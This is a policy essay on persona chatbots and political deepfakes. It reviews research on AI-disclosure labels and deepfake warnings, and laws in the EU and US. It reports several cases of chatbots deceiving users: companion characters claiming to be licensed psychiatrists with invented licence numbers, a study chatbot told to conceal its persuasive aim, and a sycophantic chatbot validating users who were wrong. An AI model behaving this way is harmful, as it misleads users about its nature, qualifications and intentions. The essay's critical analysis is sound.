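The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain from the existence of convincing fakes. Someone caught on a real recording can claim it was computer-generated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, found across several studies that politicians can gain support by calling a real scandal fake, and that this works on people of different parties. The excuse was less believable when the evidence was a video rather than a written report.

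Persona chatbots make it easier for people to dismiss genuine written evidence as fake. If a senator's real email leaks, she can claim that someone had a chatbot write it in her style, and readers know that this would be easy. People watching for machines do reject genuine messages, as some study participants did when they mistook their own friends for programs.

It is harder to show that awareness of fakes has reduced trust in general. Washington University in St. Louis reports that half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, accepted real footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after his re-election. A real clip of Trump urging precautions against Covid was accepted by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. People clearly reject some genuine videos, but they rejected unwelcome evidence long before deepfakes existed, and the comparison can't show how much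 fakes have added to that tendency. In the Irish experiment, 33% of participants called a true story fake, but the researchers had just asked them to look for fakes.

Dobber and colleagues cite a British experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick that provides better evidence of causation. It used a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele speaks as Obama. Some of the 2,005 participants saw a version that left out the ending, where Peele reveals the trick. The researchers found no evidence that this version misled people, but it left many unsure whether the video was real, and those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less. The researchers randomised which version people saw but could not randomise who became unsure, so the evidence that uncertainty reduces trust is weaker.

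Dismissing a damaging recording as AI-generated doesn't always work. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said this about a recording of himself. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters disagreed, because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought no AI could produce. Their comments also showed less trust and more uncertainty than comments about an actual deepfake, though some of that distrust may have been aimed at Ardol. Software can now imitate slang much better than it could in 2023, so the public may be more likely to believe the next politician who makes this claim.

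Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost if recordings could no longer be trusted. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, discusses Regina Rini's argument that recordings are an "epistemic backstop", meaning that they make what people tell each other more reliable because a recording could expose a lie. Sorell replies that other evidence does this too, and that deepfakes don't outweigh everything else people know. Rini's worry applies more to cloned voices than to text, which never had the same authority because anyone could make up a quotation.

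### The case for imitating people anyway

If every imitation required consent, politicians could block jokes about themselves, and they would refuse their harshest critics first. Impressionists and cartoonists don't ask permission. Fans have long written stories about real musicians, and K-pop fans now make chatbots of them. Teachers who want a class to question a chatbot of Charles Darwin can't get his consent.

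Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* finds that most of the deepfakes in one database were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd jokes, and many promoted a candidate. But the user who had Muse play Vanniall wouldn't have been trying to mislead anyone either, so the lack of intent to mislead doesn't settle whether an imitation is acceptable.

A satirical chatbot also differs from a sketch because nobody writes its lines in advance. A comedian chooses every word and can defend it, but a chatbot's maker writes a description, and each user draws out different replies. A chatbot built as political satire may therefore be used for romantic roleplay within hours.

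Suppose a chatbot plays the president as a vain man who answers every policy question by boasting about his golf. Nobody would mistake it for him, but users might still think less of him afterwards, as viewers did of Pelosi. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people, describes how obviously artificial depictions can also serve political persuasion. But satirists have always wanted their audience to think less of the powerful, and a rule against that would ban political cartoons. The chatbot becomes objectionable if it mixes in believable false facts, such as an invented illness, because users may remember the illness after forgetting where they heard it. Permission to mock the president also doesn't cover sexual roleplay with an imitation of him in a private chat, which makes no point to any audience.

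An accurate imitation of a living critic is harder to judge. A chatbot trained on a film critic's 2,000 reviews might nearly always predict her verdict, and a notice on its page might make clear that she has nothing to do with it, but she might still want it removed. It would create few false beliefs, but it would give opinions in her name on films she hasn't seen, and some readers might stop paying for her column. Accurate words can also give an unfair impression. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* describes a Republican deepfake in which the Democratic candidate James Talarico reads his own old tweets aloud, with sound effects that make him seem strange.

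A film critic's reviews are public, and anyone may summarise or attack them. But if she objects to a chatbot speaking as her, her objection should usually prevail, because a chatbot that quoted the reviews and referred to her as "she" would give readers almost everything they wanted. The objection is weaker when it comes from someone in power. When Bentley Hensel built a chatbot of Congressman Don Beyer to debate him, Beyer was asking for votes, and voters have a stronger claim to examine a candidate than filmgoers have to examine a critic.

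A label identifying a chatbot as a parody doesn't help people who see its answers without the label. Suppose a chatbot that parodies a senator has a clear notice at the top of its page. A user asks about the tax on vacant homes, gets a sensible reply in favour of it, and posts a screenshot without the notice. Readers would recognise an absurd reply as a joke, but they have no reason to doubt that a sensible one came from the senator, so the most plausible answers are the most misleading.

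The person who cropped the screenshot deserves most of the blame, but the maker could have foreseen it. The maker could give the character a silly name that appears in every reply, or have it turn serious policy questions into jokes. A determined forger could still edit the name out, or type a false quotation without using a chatbot, so the maker can't reasonably be held responsible for every fake. But the maker can reasonably be expected to ensure that the replies themselves read as parody. Meta's Taylor Swift chatbots were labeled as parody, but their replies did not read that way, because they invited users to her house.

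## Which labels, limits and laws apply, and do they work?

The most common rule for persona chatbots requires a notice that a machine is answering. This notice can correct what users believe about the chatbot, but it hasn't made chatbots less persuasive in experiments. It also doesn't show whether a public figure actually holds the views the chatbot expresses. Rules against deceptive impersonation mostly cover faces and voices, so they often don't apply to chatbots that only produce text.

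### Labels that say "AI"

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by even 2 points compared with no label. However, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views so that any effect of the labels would be easier to detect.

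Other experiments have found that AI labels make arguments seem weaker. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans, especially human experts. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, just as they can distrust a chatbot and still be persuaded by it.

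AI labels may have so little effect because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98–99% of the 1,500 British participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

A fuller notice in the same experiment worked much better. It quoted the chatbot's real instructions, which were to argue for a stated position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade. The average change in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3. Participants argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, though they were no angrier. Because the notice disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that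 a warning that ChatGPT favours the other party also made it less persuasive, so people seem to react more to a chatbot's purpose than to the fact that it is a chatbot.

A notice about purpose relies on the campaign to write it honestly. The experiment also required everyone to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter outside a study might read the notice and close the chat at once.

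For companion characters, the more important beliefs are that the chatbot is a fair judge and that it cares. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this could harm relationships and wellbeing.

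The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They didn't measurably change how sure people were that they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. There could still be a small benefit that the experiment missed, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's certainty that they were right. None of the banners reduced the feeling of being understood, validated and cared for. A label on a Daenerys chatbot may therefore not reduce the feeling that makes a user guilty about logging off.

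### Labels that say "this person didn't say it"

A notice could instead state that the senator neither wrote nor approved the chatbot's answers and may disagree with them. That would directly address the renter's false belief about the senator. No published experiment seems to have tested such a notice on a persona chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from warnings on fake videos.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a video in which an invented local official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before watching, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read that this particular video had been identified as a deepfake. The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty because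 of what they saw.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a control group that couldn't hear the confession, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some people ignored the warning, but of the 47 participants who had seen either warning and agreed that the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to find Carter guilty.

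This result is hard to interpret because Carter was invented. Participants had no real facts about him to check the confession against, and some may have treated it as part of a story. Each group also had only about 40 people. But a much larger study found a similar effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a fake witness who accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably fake and its content probably false made people less sure of his guilt, but they still believed in it more than people who had never seen the video did.

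When the researchers falsely labelled the genuine recording a deepfake, the share of people who believed the confession fell by 24 percentage points (bottom row of the table). The general warning also made people doubt Carter's guilt when the recording was genuine, and it didn't make them better at recognising the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for that reason.

Unlike a video's maker, a persona chatbot's maker can put the correction inside the reply. A chatbot speaking as a senator could link each answer to a speech or vote, or state that it has found none. If the senator authorised the chatbot, the label needs to be more specific than "AI", for example "the senator approved this chatbot but has not read this answer".

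### What the companies allow

The large AI companies restrict imitation mainly when it could deceive people. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive, unless the user discloses it. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids convincing people that they are talking to a human when they aren't, and requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a session. None of these policies seems to forbid privately asking a chatbot to speak as Napoleon or a serving senator.

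Meta's rules banned "direct impersonation" but allowed labelled parodies, and the Taylor Swift chatbots showed the results. Character.ai cited its ban on impersonation when it removed the chatbot of Jennifer Ann Crecente, but Lee and Joseph found that Character.ai users often talked to imitations of real people.

No independent audit seems to have compared how well the five companies enforce these rules. Known cases suggest that they often act after a complaint or a journalist's call. OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot after press coverage of the bot, and Meta deleted its celebrity chatbots shortly before Reuters published its story about them. Acting on complaints and press inquiries protects people who find out they are being imitated, but a private person may never find out.

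Owners of fictional characters have better legal tools, because copyright and trademark law protect the characters whatever users believe about them. In September 2025 Disney demanded that Character.ai remove chatbots based on Disney characters, including Elsa and Darth Vader, and Character.ai took them down. The demand cited the harm such chatbots could do to children, but children can still talk to an ice queen chatbot that acts like Elsa without using her name.

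Technical limits can work where labels fail, but they also block harmless requests. Mark Sewards found this when he tightened AI Mark's guardrails so much that it could hardly hold a conversation.

### Keeping teenagers out

Character.ai's strictest limit is on age. In October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18. It first capped their chat time at two hours a day, then ended the chats by 25 November. They could still read old conversations and make videos and images. To find minors who had lied about their age, the company used outside firms' checks and its own software, which estimates age from how an account is used.

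The minors' accounts at stake in the company's sale show that it has identified many teenagers, but it is unknown how many others still get through because the company has classed them as adults.

Any software that sorts teenagers from adults will misclassify some of each. Suppose a site has 1 million teenage and 10 million adult users, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would let in 50,000 teenagers and ask 500,000 adults to prove their age, perhaps with a photo of an identity document. Setting the software to flag more users as teenagers would let in fewer teenagers but ask more adults for proof. Some adults would refuse to link their identity to conversations they consider private.

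The ban was meant to protect teenagers from harmful chats, but it also took characters away from those who used them to calm exam nerves or rehearse a difficult conversation. Nobody has established how many teenagers the chats harmed or how many used them in these helpful ways, so the ban is a precaution and can't yet be called a success or a failure.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

A fictional character can also make a false claim about real life. According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, an investigator from the Pennsylvania agency that licenses professionals opened a Character.ai account in spring 2026 and searched for "psychiatry". The many results included Emilie, a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and empty.

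The state alleges that the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that when the investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, the chatbot said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Britain and Pennsylvania, and it gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

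In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's developer under a state law that makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise medicine, or try to offer to, without a licence (Route Fifty, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals*, 2026). The state calls the suit the first of its kind by a governor and asks for an order to stop the company's characters from posing as licensed professionals (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). The hard legal question is whether a company practises medicine when one of its characters claims to be a doctor but a notice says that everything the character says is fiction.

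Reporters at the news organisation Spotlight PA then repeated the investigator's test on other popular companion and role-play services (White, 2026, *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). They chose or created a doctor character on each, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", who had more than 1,300 followers, suggested depression and gave her licence number as 12345. When tested under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed.

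The test shows that these services lacked a particular limit, but not how often patients are misled, because the reporters asked for the numbers and on some services had to create the doctor first. Replika's character first recommended seeing a healthcare provider, and gave a number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Kindroid replied to White that its model had invented a detail to match the role, as it might invent a patient's history. That accurately describes how a language model works, but a user can't tell from the chatbot's answer that the number is invented.

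The services all relied on disclaimers. Many, including Character.ai, display them prominently, and the rest put them in the terms of service. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, told White that she doubted such notices get through to users. The disclaimers also conflict with what the characters say. A character may appear under a banner that labels everything as fiction, yet answer a direct question about its qualifications with an official-looking number. Some users will believe the character because its answer is more specific than the banner.

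### Europe's disclosure rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement covers text and applies to foreign companies that offer their chatbots in the EU.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule strictly, although they don't bind courts. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, so any service in White's test that relies on one would need something more visible. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do, but AI companions will probably need to repeat it because users may become attached to them. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused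 about what it is. On that reading, a Taylor Swift chatbot that insists it is the real singer breaks the rule, even if a label above the chat says it is an AI.

The guidelines come closest to addressing who is behind a chatbot in a passage about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for somebody. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A campaign's texting bot might count as an agent. If so, it would have to name the campaign, a disclosure that American voters can't expect.

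A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires labels on deepfakes, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the definition covers only images, audio and video. A cloned voice like AI Mark's would qualify if it could pass as genuine, but the same words in text would not. The Act also requires a label on AI text published to inform the public about matters such as politics, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This requirement probably doesn't cover private chats, because they are hard to describe as published.

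People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons, such as a hobbyist who makes a senator chatbot on a character site, are exempt from the labelling duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The company running the site must still tell users that they are talking to an AI, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to say that the real senator disagrees with what the chatbot says. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large firms.

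Europe has also banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The ban covers images, so it may not apply to a written scene like the one Muse produced for Vanniall.

The British regulator Ofcom said in November 2024 that chatbots made by users, including imitations of real people, can fall under the Online Safety Act. The act covers text, but it targets illegal content and content harmful to children, which don't include a polite chatbot's misstatements of an MP's views.

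### American rules

California's companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a clear notice that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and tell them to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would also require frequent reminders, but White reported in June that the state's House had not voted on it.

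A 2019 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing only that it is using a bot.

More than two dozen states have passed rules on deepfakes in elections, but most of them concern altered images, audio or video. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that calls using AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire. The ruling doesn't affect text-only chatbots. A federal statute on campaign fraud forbids candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages them, and the Federal Election Commission said in 2024 that this applies whatever technology they use. That part of the law generally wouldn't cover someone with no link to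 a campaign.

Many states also let people control commercial use of their names, not only their faces and voices. This control over names is the most promising protection against text-only imitation, especially when a company charges for access to a chatbot that uses a star's name. It applies less well to a free chatbot that imitates an unknown teenager. The NO FAKES Act, a national version that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone rights over realistic digital copies of their voice or appearance, but not over written imitations of how they think.

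Defamation law covers text too, if a false statement damages someone's reputation. A label can weaken a defamation claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and hadn't believed the accusation. A disclaimer may therefore protect a company in court even if it would do little to stop a more trusting reader from believing a false statement.

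| Rule | What it mainly addresses | Does it cover text-only imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbot notice | Belief that a human is answering | Yes, but only that belief |
| EU AI Act, deepfake label | Belief that a recording is genuine | No |
| California companion law | Belief that a human is answering, and risks to users | Yes, but not the figure's views |
| California bot law | Hidden bots in sales and elections | Yes, but not the figure's views |
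| State election deepfake laws | False recordings of candidates | Mostly no |
| Federal campaign fraud statute | Candidates who pose as their opponents | Yes, in narrow cases |
| State name and likeness laws | Commercial use of an identity | Sometimes, because they cover names |
| NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Realistic copies of a voice or face | No |
| Defamation law | False statements that damage a reputation | Yes, if the claim is harmful enough |

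Almost none of these rules apply to the chatbot that presents a senator as supporting a vacancy tax, because its maker is a private person who sells nothing, uses no recording and doesn't accuse the senator of anything disgraceful.

### Speech, satire and fiction

Legislators could close that gap by banning unauthorised imitation in text, but American courts would probably reject such a ban. California tried to restrict deceptive election deepfakes in 2024. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks, partly because the label it required on parodies would have filled the screen of the video at issue in the case. In August 2025 he struck the law down as a violation of free speech. Whether a chatbot's own words count as protected speech is less settled, and the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to assume that they do.

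Likeness law has its own test for creative work, which is whether the artist has added enough to the person's likeness. In 2001 California's Supreme Court ruled that an artist needed permission to sell T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because he had added too little of his own. Two years later it protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm. The same test would favour a chatbot president who answers everything with golf over a faithful copy of a film critic. The faithful copy would protect users from false beliefs about the critic, but it would also make it easier for her to sue.

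The European guidelines set lighter labelling rules for fiction. Deepfakes that are evidently satirical or fictional need only a discreet label that doesn't spoil the work, and an AI character in a single-player video game needs no notice if everyone can tell that no human is controlling the character. If a work mixes satire with information, the stricter rule applies. That makes sense for a chatbot that parodies a senator but gives believable answers about housing.

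A notice outside the story does little harm to the fiction. Readers don't enjoy a Sherlock Holmes story less because Doyle's name is on the cover. Frequent reminders do more harm, particularly in a frightening or romantic scene, and there is little evidence that they change anything except users' opinion of the software. Removing characters or excluding whole age groups does the most harm because it also ends the good conversations.

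Limits on a few specific claims would leave most stories unaffected. A character in a hospital drama has to be able to call herself a doctor, and a writer may want her to be a bad one, but she hardly ever needs to give a Pennsylvania licence number to a user who has described real symptoms. A senator in a political satire can likewise make impossible promises to voters, but if a user sincerely asks whether the real senator's office built the chatbot, the chatbot can answer no without ruining the story.
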